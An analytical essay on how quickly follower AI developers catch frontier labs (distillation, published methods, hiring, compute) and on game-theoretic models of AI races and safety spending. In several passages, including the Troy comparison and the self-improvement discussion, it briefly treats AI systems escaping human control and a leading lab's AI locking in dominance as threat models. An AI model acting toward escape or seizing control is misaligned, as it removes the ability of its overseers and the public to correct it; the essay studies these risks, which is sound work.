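Extending a trend in these numbers is risky. In June 2026, *Prediction* (2026), by Doubleword, a company that helps customers run AI models, fitted a straight line to the lags on Artificial Analysis' index and projected that they would reach zero around 3 December. Doubleword warned that other tests gave different results. In early December, the best open model was still 13 points behind Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the current version of that index.

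### Reading what rivals publish

A follower with enough chips can use published weights the same day, but if the leader publishes only its method, the follower has to train its own model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses three months as a plausible length for a training run. A follower that learned the method and started training on the day the leader's model came out would therefore still be three months behind, close to the smallest lags in the estimates above.

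Followers also need time to find out which parts of a paper matter. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Epoch takes this as evidence that reading other people's work hasn't spared them most of the cost of research.

Publication can shorten a follower's lag only if the follower learns more from it than the leader does, and leaders read published papers too. DeepSeek published GRPO, a way to train reasoning models with less compute, and American companies could use it as easily as Chinese ones.

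### Working out a secret method

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November, and Alibaba followed a week later and Google in December. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's preview, and Moonshot released its own reasoning model the same day.

OpenAI kept the details of o1 secret, but it had announced that it trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and is rewarded for the ones that work. It had also shown that o1 did better when it thought for longer. Rivals therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly which methods to try. After R1 came out, Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile, which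 several runners managed soon after Roger Bannister showed it was possible.

Four months may underestimate the lag, because the preview was weaker than the full version of o1, which OpenAI opened to other companies' software in December 2024. That version scored about 143 on Epoch's index, and an improved R1 scored 142 more than five months later, in May 2025. Good test results also didn't make R1 useful for paid work straight away. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for anything economically valuable, unlike the open models of summer 2026.

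Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train R1, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1. Followers can often save compute because they don't have to repeat the approaches that the leader tried and abandoned.

### Learning from a rival's answers

In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights. Developers openly distill their own models, for instance to make small, cheap versions. Distillation becomes controversial when a company uses it on a competitor's model and the competitor's terms of service forbid it.

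DeepSeek demonstrated the method by training smaller models on R1's answers. The sizes below are the number of weights a model uses for each piece of text. AIME is a mathematics competition. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, each with four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Size | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 itself | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Large copy | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
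| Medium copy | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Small copy | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The large copy kept most of R1's ability, but the small one scored less than half as high as R1 on both tests. Copies may also do worse on subjects the collected answers don't cover.

Epoch guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation lets a developer reach roughly the same general ability with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. This makes it the most convincing of the explanations Epoch considers for how developers with little compute keep up. But Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models, points out that distillation alone is not enough to produce a strong reasoning model, which also has to learn from its own trial and error. The follower therefore still has to build the practice tasks and pay for that training.

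In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Google complained that somebody had prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times to learn how it reasons, according to Fast Company Middle East. In September, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that American federal agencies had since accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on abilities extracted from American models.

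DeepSeek had answered a similar charge about R1 in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on the model. The company said it hadn't trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by OpenAI's models. Osmonbekov cites analysts who accept that distillation may have helped Chinese companies but think efficient use of compute also explains their progress.

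Anthropic's figures suggest that distillation mattered much more to some companies than to others. Epoch estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, when about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. If the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic detected from DeepSeek were as long as MiniMax's, DeepSeek got only about 1.2 billion tokens. Even a small number of answers can be valuable if a developer uses the stronger model to grade its own model's work. But 150,000 exchanges seem unlikely to explain most of what DeepSeek achieved, unless it made many more that Anthropic didn't detect.

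### Hiring and stealing

Anthropic is probably the best example of a company that caught up with the help of people from a rival. Former OpenAI employees, including several who had worked on GPT-3, founded it in 2021, and by March 2024 its Claude 3 Opus was beating GPT-4 on many tests. Meta tried something similar in 2025, when it hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals. Its Muse Spark model scored 155.1 on Epoch's index in April 2026, a level that OpenAI and Anthropic had passed two months earlier. Anthropic and Meta also spent billions of dollars on compute, so the arrival of people from rivals doesn't explain all of their progress.

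Staff moving between companies does less to explain DeepSeek's progress. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's papers and found in 2025 that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. Higher pay also draws people towards the leaders. According to Epoch, a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch therefore doubts that staff who move help followers much more than leaders.

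Theft is the hardest route to measure because thieves, and often their victims, keep it secret. In 2023 an intruder read employees' discussions on one of OpenAI's internal forums. The company told its staff but not the public, who learned of it from the *New York Times* more than a year later. A rival that stole the leader's weights would catch up as soon as it could run them, but it would fall behind again with the leader's next release unless it also learned how to improve them. Stolen notes about methods could help for longer. No publicly known theft, including Linwei Ding's from Google, explains how any of today's leading developers caught up.

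### What copying cannot supply

The largest remaining difference is compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, and Chinese chipmakers haven't caught up.

A developer with less compute can partly make up for it with better methods. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with about 10²⁵ operations, roughly a seventh of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5. V4 Pro matched GPT-5 in CAISI's tests eight months later. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on Epoch's index than xAI's Grok 4, which was six months older and may have used more than 80 times as much compute.

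A rough calculation shows how much of a lag would remain if everybody knew the same methods. Suppose that each developer's compute doubles every six months, as Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes, and that better methods make each unit of compute three times as productive every year. Together, these make a developer's effective compute grow 4 × 3 = 12 times a year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is then behind by

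log 10 / log 12 = 0.93 years

or about 11 months. If distillation shrinks its disadvantage from tenfold to threefold, the lag falls to log 3 / log 12 = 0.44 years, or a little over five months. This is close to the measured lags, but that could be a coincidence, since other assumptions would also produce five months. The calculation does show that a follower can know everything the leader knows and still be most of a year behind.

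Private data is a smaller obstacle, because a follower can buy some of it. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American firms help supply the data that Chinese developers use to train their models. A follower has more difficulty getting what rivals learn from their own customers, such as which of a coding assistant's changes programmers accept and which they undo.

Researchers also learn from failed experiments, which papers seldom describe. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can run fewer experiments and may not be able to test whether a method that works on a small model also works on a large one. Epoch notes that some methods, including the transformer, save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, which also favours whoever has the most chips.

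Epoch thought in April that the lag had not changed much because the overall difference in compute probably hadn't either. It expected the difference in compute to grow over the next few years, as American companies finish data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each. Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening.

### Whether sharing keeps the lag short

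Companies that share very little with one another are closer together than the followers that read papers and use public weights, which are only a few months behind. Sharing may therefore not be what keeps those followers close. Between February and April 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that scored 156.6, 156.1 and 156.2 on Epoch's index. At the usual rate of progress, the difference between the highest and lowest scores amounts to about two weeks. None of the three companies published its model's weights or explained in detail how it had trained the model. All three had a great deal of compute and hired from the same small group of researchers.

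The leading American companies also published much less after 2022. If their papers had been the main reason followers stayed close, the lag should have grown considerably. Epoch's averages rose only from three months to four, and this may be an effect of the dates it chose. But distillation became more useful during the same years, and Chinese companies began to publish more, which may have made up for the loss of American papers. Separating these causes would require a period in which only one of them changed. The current crackdown on distillation won't provide that, because Chinese developers are also short of chips.

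Chinese developers have been improving faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis' index since the autumn of 2025, according to scaling01. He suggests distillation as one cause, but also that progress is easier once somebody else has shown how to make it, and that the skills the index tests are easy to train for. He compared only the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, which may have been lucky.

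The evidence suggests that sharing helps developers that would otherwise be far behind, such as those with a tenth of the leaders' compute, and probably saves them months. Companies with similar resources don't seem to need it, since they have stayed close together while keeping most of their work secret.

### Why three months may matter more later

A lag of the same length matters more once AI speeds up research, and Gan uses a scenario to show how much more. In it, capability runs from 0, where AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1, speeding up along the way because its compute keeps growing and better models help with the research. At level 1, research goes ten times as fast as at level 0 with the same compute.

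With Gan's numbers, the leader's capability after t months is

F = −log₁₀(1 − 0.492 × (2^(t/12) − 1))

Now suppose that a follower takes exactly the same path three months later.

| Months since the leader started | Leader | Follower | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The leader takes 15 months to get halfway and only three more to finish, so the follower, three months behind, is only halfway when the leader finishes. The lag stays the same, but the gap in capability is about nine times as large at the end as it was after six months.

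Gan chose these numbers as an illustration rather than a forecast. A system halfway along his scale isn't necessarily half as useful as a finished one. The result also depends on progress speeding up. If the leader had advanced at a constant rate, the follower would have been at 0.83 when the leader finished.

The example also assumes that the follower can stay three months behind until the end. Today's followers keep up partly by training on the outputs of models that the leaders sell to anyone. A leader whose models did most of its research might keep the best ones for itself, and its rivals would then have no new outputs to train on just when the capability gap was growing fastest.

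## Why a race can lower spending on safety

If a developer spends three extra months testing a model, a rival may release one just as good in the meantime. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar problem for governments, which may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow their own developers if they think other countries won't do the same. But neglecting safety is also risky for the developer, because a system that goes badly wrong may be worth nothing to it. How much safety a developer gives up depends on how much it expects to gain by going faster.

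### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

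A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping every precaution. If µ is 10, this seldom changes who wins, because the teams' capabilities usually differ by more than 1. If µ is 0.1, a team that is slightly less careful than the others will probably beat them.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system works. The number e, called enmity, measures how much worse a rival's success is for a team than its own. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors found that the Nash equilibrium in the teams' choices of safety depends on what the teams know.

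**Teams that know nothing.** Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. This is less strange than it sounds, since a laboratory may know exactly what staff and computers it has without knowing how hard the problem is. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, because the system works with probability s and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when

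se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

If two teams race with e = 1 and µ = 2, both choose full safety (s = 1). A team that lowered its safety to 0.9 would win about 5 percentage points more often. But it would also face a 10% risk of disaster in the half of races it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain. With five teams, the same cut still adds about 5 points to a team's chance of winning, but the added risk takes away only 2 points, because the team would otherwise have won only a fifth of the races. The teams therefore lower their safety to 0.4, and the risk of disaster rises to 60%.

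**Teams that know their own capability.** The equilibrium is now

s = c/(e(n − 1) + 1)

again with a maximum of 1. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, this is s = c/2, which is easy to check. If your rival follows this rule, its score is half its capability, so you win if its capability is below 2(c − s). The probability of that is c − s. Your system works with probability s, so your expected payoff is s(c − s), which is highest when s is half of c. The more capable team always wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 33%.

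**Teams that know everyone's capability.** The most capable team wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the second team, ∆. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to reduce its own safety to just below s − ∆, so its payoff would be slightly less than s − ∆. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The leader can therefore be as safe as it likes until s − ∆ is more than s(1 − e), which gives

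s = ∆/e

or 1 if the lead is larger than e. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead has a safety of only 0.2, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. Averaging over all possible leads gives a risk of 42% for two teams.

| What teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

### Why knowledge raises the risk

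A team that doesn't know its own capability or its rivals' has to choose one level of safety for every race it might be in. Taking more risk changes the result only if a rival is close, and with two teams this isn't likely enough to justify the extra danger in all the other cases. Once teams know their capabilities, they can tell when lowering their safety would help them. A team with a capability of 0.4 knows it is probably behind, so it lowers its safety to 0.2. Two teams that can see they are nearly level keep lowering their safety to get ahead of each other until they have little left. A team that discovers it is far ahead can't offset these reductions by becoming safer, because it was already completely safe.

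Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only your own when µ and e are both low. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), later research found that making capabilities public usually reduces the risk, except in very hostile races where cutting corners on safety almost guarantees victory.

### What shared code does in this model

Armstrong and his co-authors didn't calculate what happens when teams share code, but their formulas suggest that sharing would raise the risk by making teams more alike, which lowers µ. But the paper also lists sharing technology as a way to build trust, which would lower e and reduce the risk.

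If everyone's capability is public, these two effects can cancel exactly. Write k for µ/e. When k is at least 1, the formula for the risk becomes

1 − k/(n + 1) + (k − 1)ⁿ⁺¹/((n + 1)kⁿ)

For a given number of teams, the risk depends only on k, so halving both µ and e does not change the risk. This is an inference from the formulas, not a result in the paper. The next table applies this inference to two teams.

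| | Know nothing | Know their own capability | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing (µ = 2, e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Sharing makes teams more alike (µ = 1, e = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Sharing also builds trust (µ = 1, e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

If teams know only their own capability, halving enmity is not enough to offset a halving of their capabilities. It changes their rule for choosing safety (s) from s = c/2 to s = c/1.5, where c is capability, which makes them only a third safer at any given capability.

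Shared code may also let more teams compete. If five teams compete instead of two and everyone's capability is public, enmity has to fall from 1 to about 0.44 to keep the risk at 42%. Adding teams can reduce the risk only if the teams know nothing about each other and µ is high. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 5, for example, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

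Publishing models doesn't seem to have made American and Chinese developers trust each other more, given the American accusations of distillation. A private deal might do more for safety than publication. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* cites a finding that a leader can gain by giving a follower some of its technology in exchange for leaving the race, provided the two aren't too close in the race. Such a deal would reduce the number of teams instead of increasing it, as publication can.

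Nobody has measured µ or e for real developers, so the percentages in these tables are not forecasts. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that the model's teams choose only once, so they can't react to what others do. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that a disaster in the model hurts every team equally, whereas a real accident might ruin only the company that caused it, which would give that company more reason to be careful. The model also leaves out that some safety work makes products better. For example, customers prefer a coding assistant that doesn't delete their files, so a company may work on preventing this even if it cares only about winning.

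### How a budget gets divided

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models spending more directly. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which makes it more likely to reach AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. If more companies share the same total resources, they spend a larger part of the total on speed.

They also found that when there are more than a certain number of companies, they all race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Suppose that winning is worth 100, a catastrophe is worth −200 to everybody, and AGI has a 40% chance of causing one. A company with no rivals would expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20 from building AGI, so it wouldn't build it. But if nine others are going to build it anyway, a company that stays out expects −0.4 × 200 = −80. If it joins and has a one-in-ten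 chance of winning, it expects −80 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 100 = −74. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that companies suffer from a catastrophe whether they take part or not, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

This could explain why heads of AI companies warn about their own technology and ask for regulation while spending billions on it. In the example, all ten companies would be better off under a rule that stopped everybody, but none gains by stopping alone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument about the United States and China, and calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region". Both arguments assume that a rival will go ahead regardless. The example also assumes that the tenth company doesn't add to the danger. If its entry raised the risk of catastrophe from 40% to 43%, its expected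 result would be about −80.3, slightly worse than if it stayed out.

Limiting resources such as chips doesn't always help in this model. Giving each company more resources can make AGI safer when there are few companies, because they spend part of the extra on safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous when there are many. A company can also make its rivals slow down by committing to a slower and safer approach, but only if they believe the commitment.

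Economists disagree about whether more competitors always mean more danger. Polborn (2025), one of the same researchers, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion with a different model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. It assumed that everybody is in danger if an unsafe activity passes some unknown threshold. In that model, a second competitor creates the danger, but further competitors make everyone less reckless. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that the danger depends on how similar the companies' technologies are, because companies with more similar technologies are more likely to release products too early. This is a reason not to share code, though the same paper finds that some companies may instead wait too long so that they can learn from their rivals' experience.

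### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Many people who think a slowdown is impossible describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the American research organisation RAND, devised this game in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

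Suppose two AI developers compete for a prize worth 100. Each can race, or it can pace itself by going slower so that safety work can keep up. If both make the same choice, they split the prize. If only one races, it takes the whole prize. If either races, both lose everything with probability p.

| You | Your rival | Your expected payoff | If p = 0.2 | If p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Paces | 50 | 50 | 50 |
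| Race | Paces | 100(1 − p) | 80 | 30 |
| Race | Races | 50(1 − p) | 40 | 15 |
| Pace | Races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If p is below 0.5, you and your rival are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each of you does better by racing, whatever the other does, so you both race and get less than if you had both paced yourselves.

If p is above 0.5, racing against a rival that paces itself brings you less than 50, so you do better to pace yourself too if you are sure that your rival will. Mutual pacing is now stable, but so is mutual racing, because pacing alone still brings you nothing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who expects the other to chase rabbits does better to chase rabbits too.

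How sure do you have to be? If your rival paces itself with probability q, pacing is better for you when

q > (1 − p)/p

You need less trust in your rival to stay out of a race when the race is more dangerous. At p = 0.6 you need to be at least 67% sure of your rival, but at p = 0.9 you need to be only 11% sure.

Some people see no dilemma because they prefer a race in which everybody goes fast. If fast progress made the prize 20% larger, two fast racers would each expect 60(1 − p), which is more than 50 as long as p is below about 17%. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game of this kind. Two players who are always unsafe earn more in each round than two who are always safe, but they may lose everything at the end. Over the whole game, two safe players can expect 59 points each, and two unsafe players can expect 68 multiplied by the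 chance that they keep their winnings, so the unsafe players do worse when the risk of losing everything is above 13%.

### RAND's condition

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, wrote RAND's own analysis of the question. Two countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. At equal speed each has a 50% chance of being first, but a country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra danger. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

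(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 70%, which is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16. If c is 10, both countries accelerate. If c is 20, they are in a stag hunt, and an agreement to keep to the normal pace could last. Despite its title, the report concludes that the race might be either game, depending on how the two governments see the risks and rewards.

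In RAND's model, a country always wants to accelerate if its rival does, because the model assumes that both countries lose c even if the careful one reaches AGI first. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, only the winner's carelessness matters. If RAND's model worked that way, a country with the same numbers should keep to the normal pace whenever c was above 53, even against an accelerating rival. By reaching AGI first, a careful country would then prevent the disaster as well as win the prize, so it would have a reason to stay in the race and stay careful.

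Abraham and colleagues also studied a longer race in which the countries earn money from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. If c is 10, accelerating alone is worth a net 6 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, a country will keep to the normal pace if that earns it at least 0.67 more per year from ordinary AI than accelerating would. If the chance is 50%, it must earn at least 6 more. Cooperation is therefore easier while AGI seems far away. But it isn't clear that keeping to the normal pace does earn more, since AI companies have mostly won customers by releasing better models sooner.

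*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Root (2026), starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike to the model makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation may become possible when the model also includes dangers to everyone that build up over time.

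### Does the fear of losing matter?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, replies to people who think no agreement could hold. One of them, Hunter Ash, argued that nuclear deterrence works because countries can build bombs without using them, whereas building a superintelligent system and "firing" it are the same act. A country that held back couldn't retaliate if its rival succeeded. He concluded that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

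The essay gives a different threshold. Let W be the gain from winning, D the loss from a catastrophe, and 0 the payoff if nobody builds. If your rival isn't building, you gain by building only if (1 − p)W is more than pD, which means

p < W/(W + D)

If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, as Ash said. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose, because you can't lose to a rival that isn't building anything. Ash's fear of losing is a reason to race only if you doubt that your rival will hold back.

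But people do have such doubts, and the essay accepts that checking what the other side is doing is the hard part. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects an agreement to be unstable because either side could break out of it too easily. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the situation a trust dilemma and are more hopeful, because they think states that put survival first have strong reasons to cooperate.

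Both sides must also believe that the risk is above the threshold. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has said that in military AI "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that a system does what people intend. A rival that believed him would expect the United States to race. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player alone determines how much risk is stable for everybody. A reader of the LessWrong essay added that leaders may have personal reasons to hurry. If superintelligence could cure ageing, reaching it quickly might save them from dying of old age. That would increase W for them and raise the threshold.

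### When one side is ahead

The examples so far mostly treat the two sides as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race to superintelligence in which one state can be ahead. In the model, racing brings a 15% risk of losing control of the system. The paper measures the harm from losing control, C, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1 and losing the race can be worth as little as 0. "Pausing" here means developing with complete safety, since one of the states still reaches superintelligence in the end.

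The table uses their formulas for a race in which the loser gets nothing and capability largely decides the winner. In the last column, the leader would win 90% of the time if both states went at the same speed.

| Harm from losing control (C) | Equal states | One state far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.0 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.0 to 1.6 | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 1.6 to 3.7 | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, follower races |
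| 3.7 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Both pause |

A leader can be careful because it will probably win anyway, while the follower's best hope is to cut corners. If shared code made the two states equal, the effect would depend on C. At C = 3, sharing would help, because a follower that would otherwise race might agree to pause. At C = 5, both states would pause without sharing, but with sharing they would pause only if they trusted each other. Roussel and colleagues don't discuss shared code, so this is again an inference from their formulas.

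They think governments are coming to see the harm as greater, and cite opinion polls, the 2023 international declaration at Bletchley Park, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety that year. President Trump has since rescinded the order, so official concern has not risen steadily.

### Racing without a reason to race

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that even though many people are building AI as fast as they can, it doesn't follow that going fast is in their interest. She imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their strategy is a mistake because, although they are playing chess, they aren't in a chess tournament. She also compares developers to cities that each hurry to drag a huge wooden horse through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

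Grace's distinction matters because people use the race to justify endangering others and to dismiss attempts at coordination. Better information might be enough to slow developers down if they have misjudged their own interests, but it wouldn't be enough in a true prisoner's dilemma.

The comparison with Troy leaves out what makes it hard for one country to stop on its own. Soldiers inside a horse attack the city that let them in, so a cautious city can protect itself by keeping its gates shut. An AI system that escaped control in one country could harm every other country too, so holding back protects a country much less if others will go ahead anyway. Grace could answer that each additional project still adds to the danger, and that the other countries may be hurrying only because they have seen this one trying to build AI.

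### Whether there is a race worth running

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, deny that the United States and China are in a race. The race to the Moon ended with a landing, but they see no such finish line for AI. They argue that military technology spreads, so a lead is temporary. To win for good, a country would have to use its lead to conquer or permanently disable its rival, a war of domination that might provoke a nuclear response. In business, a lead is also hard to keep, because customers switch easily between models and competitors learn what works from the company ahead.

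The two law professors agree that an American lead is worth having, but think it should be weighed against other goals, as a lead in medicines or cars is. They worry most that talk of a race makes politicians treat safety rules as a luxury. Such talk can also create the race it describes, because each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response.

In the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, this argument means that e is low. If a rival's success does you little harm because you can soon copy it, you have little reason to give up safety to win. But leaks also keep rivals close together, which lowers µ and raises the risk. Whether leaks make the race safer depends on which effect is larger.

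Arbel and Tokson discuss stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, two technologies in which leads have lasted for decades. They think AI is different because knowledge about it leaks easily, whereas those industries depend on enormous investment and manufacturing skill. Their argument holds for ideas, but less so for frontier AI as a whole, which also depends on compute that a follower can't copy.

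They also consider AI systems that improve themselves, which could make a lead permanent. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow this self-improvement, so competitors would soon catch up once their own systems began improving themselves. But in Gan's scenario, a follower only three months behind is still halfway when the leader finishes. If the leader could then stop the follower, its lead would be permanent and the race would have a finish line.

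Arbel and Tokson accept that the advantages of superintelligence could be enormous, but they argue that nobody knows how to make it safe, so racing for it would be "collective suicide with extra steps". Someone who thinks the control problem is nearly solved could therefore accept everything they say about ordinary AI and still want to race for superintelligence.

Competition can also reduce safety when the race has no final winner. Having the best model for a few months is worth far less than ruling the world, but a company may still skip two weeks of testing for the extra revenue because the added risk also seems small. If it does this with every release, its safeguards could end up much weaker.

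## Whether full sharing would slow a race

The formulas of Armstrong and his co-authors suggest that shared code makes a race riskier by bringing teams closer. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, reached the opposite conclusion about much fuller sharing. In his model, if developers publish every discovery as soon as they make it, they all slow down to the pace they would have chosen together.

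### How developers choose their speed

Three equal developers go through the same period as in Gan's earlier scenario, from automated machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. Each chooses a fixed share of its compute to use for making models more capable. Another 5% always goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

If a developer spends a share x on capability research, the number of months it needs, T, follows from

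2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x)

A developer that uses 50% of its compute for research finishes in 18 months. Cutting that share to 25% delays it by only four months, to 22 months, because its compute doubles every six months whatever it does. The slower developer therefore has more chips when it reaches the later stages.

A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys the business of all three. Suppose that, without a catastrophe, each has a business worth 100 and one also wins a prize of 300 for commercial leadership. Arriving a year before both rivals raises a developer's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 55%. Developers also prefer to have their money sooner, so each month of waiting reduces its value to them by 0.25%.

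### What a month of delay is worth

The hazard is the rate at which a disaster occurs, given that it hasn't happened yet. Adding it up over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of a catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

When all three developers spend half their compute on capability research, H is 1.39 and P is 75%.

In the model, half of this danger comes from using powerful systems and builds up month by month. The other half comes from training stronger systems whose properties nobody knows yet. Going slower means more months of exposure to the systems already in use, but it also gives safety researchers more time. A year of their work cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%.

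Gan defines the value of a month as the amount by which one more month of delay lowers H. At full speed, the extra safety knowledge lowers H by about 0.11 and the extra exposure raises it by about 0.03, for a net value of 0.083, which he writes as 8.3% a month. The risk would fall from 75% to about 73%, not by 8.3 percentage points.

An extra month of delay helps developers less when they are already going slowly, because their safety research is well advanced by the time they build the most dangerous systems. Developers therefore slow down until another month of delay would do them more harm than good.

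### What a month of delay costs

Under a common rule, all three developers wait together, so nobody's chance of winning the prize changes. Each month of delay costs them only the 0.25% lost by getting their money later. They should keep slowing down until the value of another month's delay has fallen to 0.25%.

Now suppose each developer chooses for itself, but a lottery decides who gets the prize. A developer that waits alone still gives up 0.25%, but it removes only a third of the danger that would disappear if all three waited. Waiting makes sense only if the value of a month is at least 3 × 0.25% = 0.75%.

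In a real contest, arriving a month after its rivals also lowers a developer's chance of the prize from 33.3% to 31.7%. Its expected reward falls from 200 to 195, or by about 2.5%, which brings the total loss from waiting to 2.75%. Because the developer still removes only a third of the danger, the value of a month has to be at least three times that loss, or about 8.3%, to justify waiting.

For N developers, the threshold is

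Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly cost of getting money later, κ is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers could earn. Here r is 0.25%, κ is 7.5% and π is a half.

| | Threshold for waiting another month | Compute spent on capability research | Time taken | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
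| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

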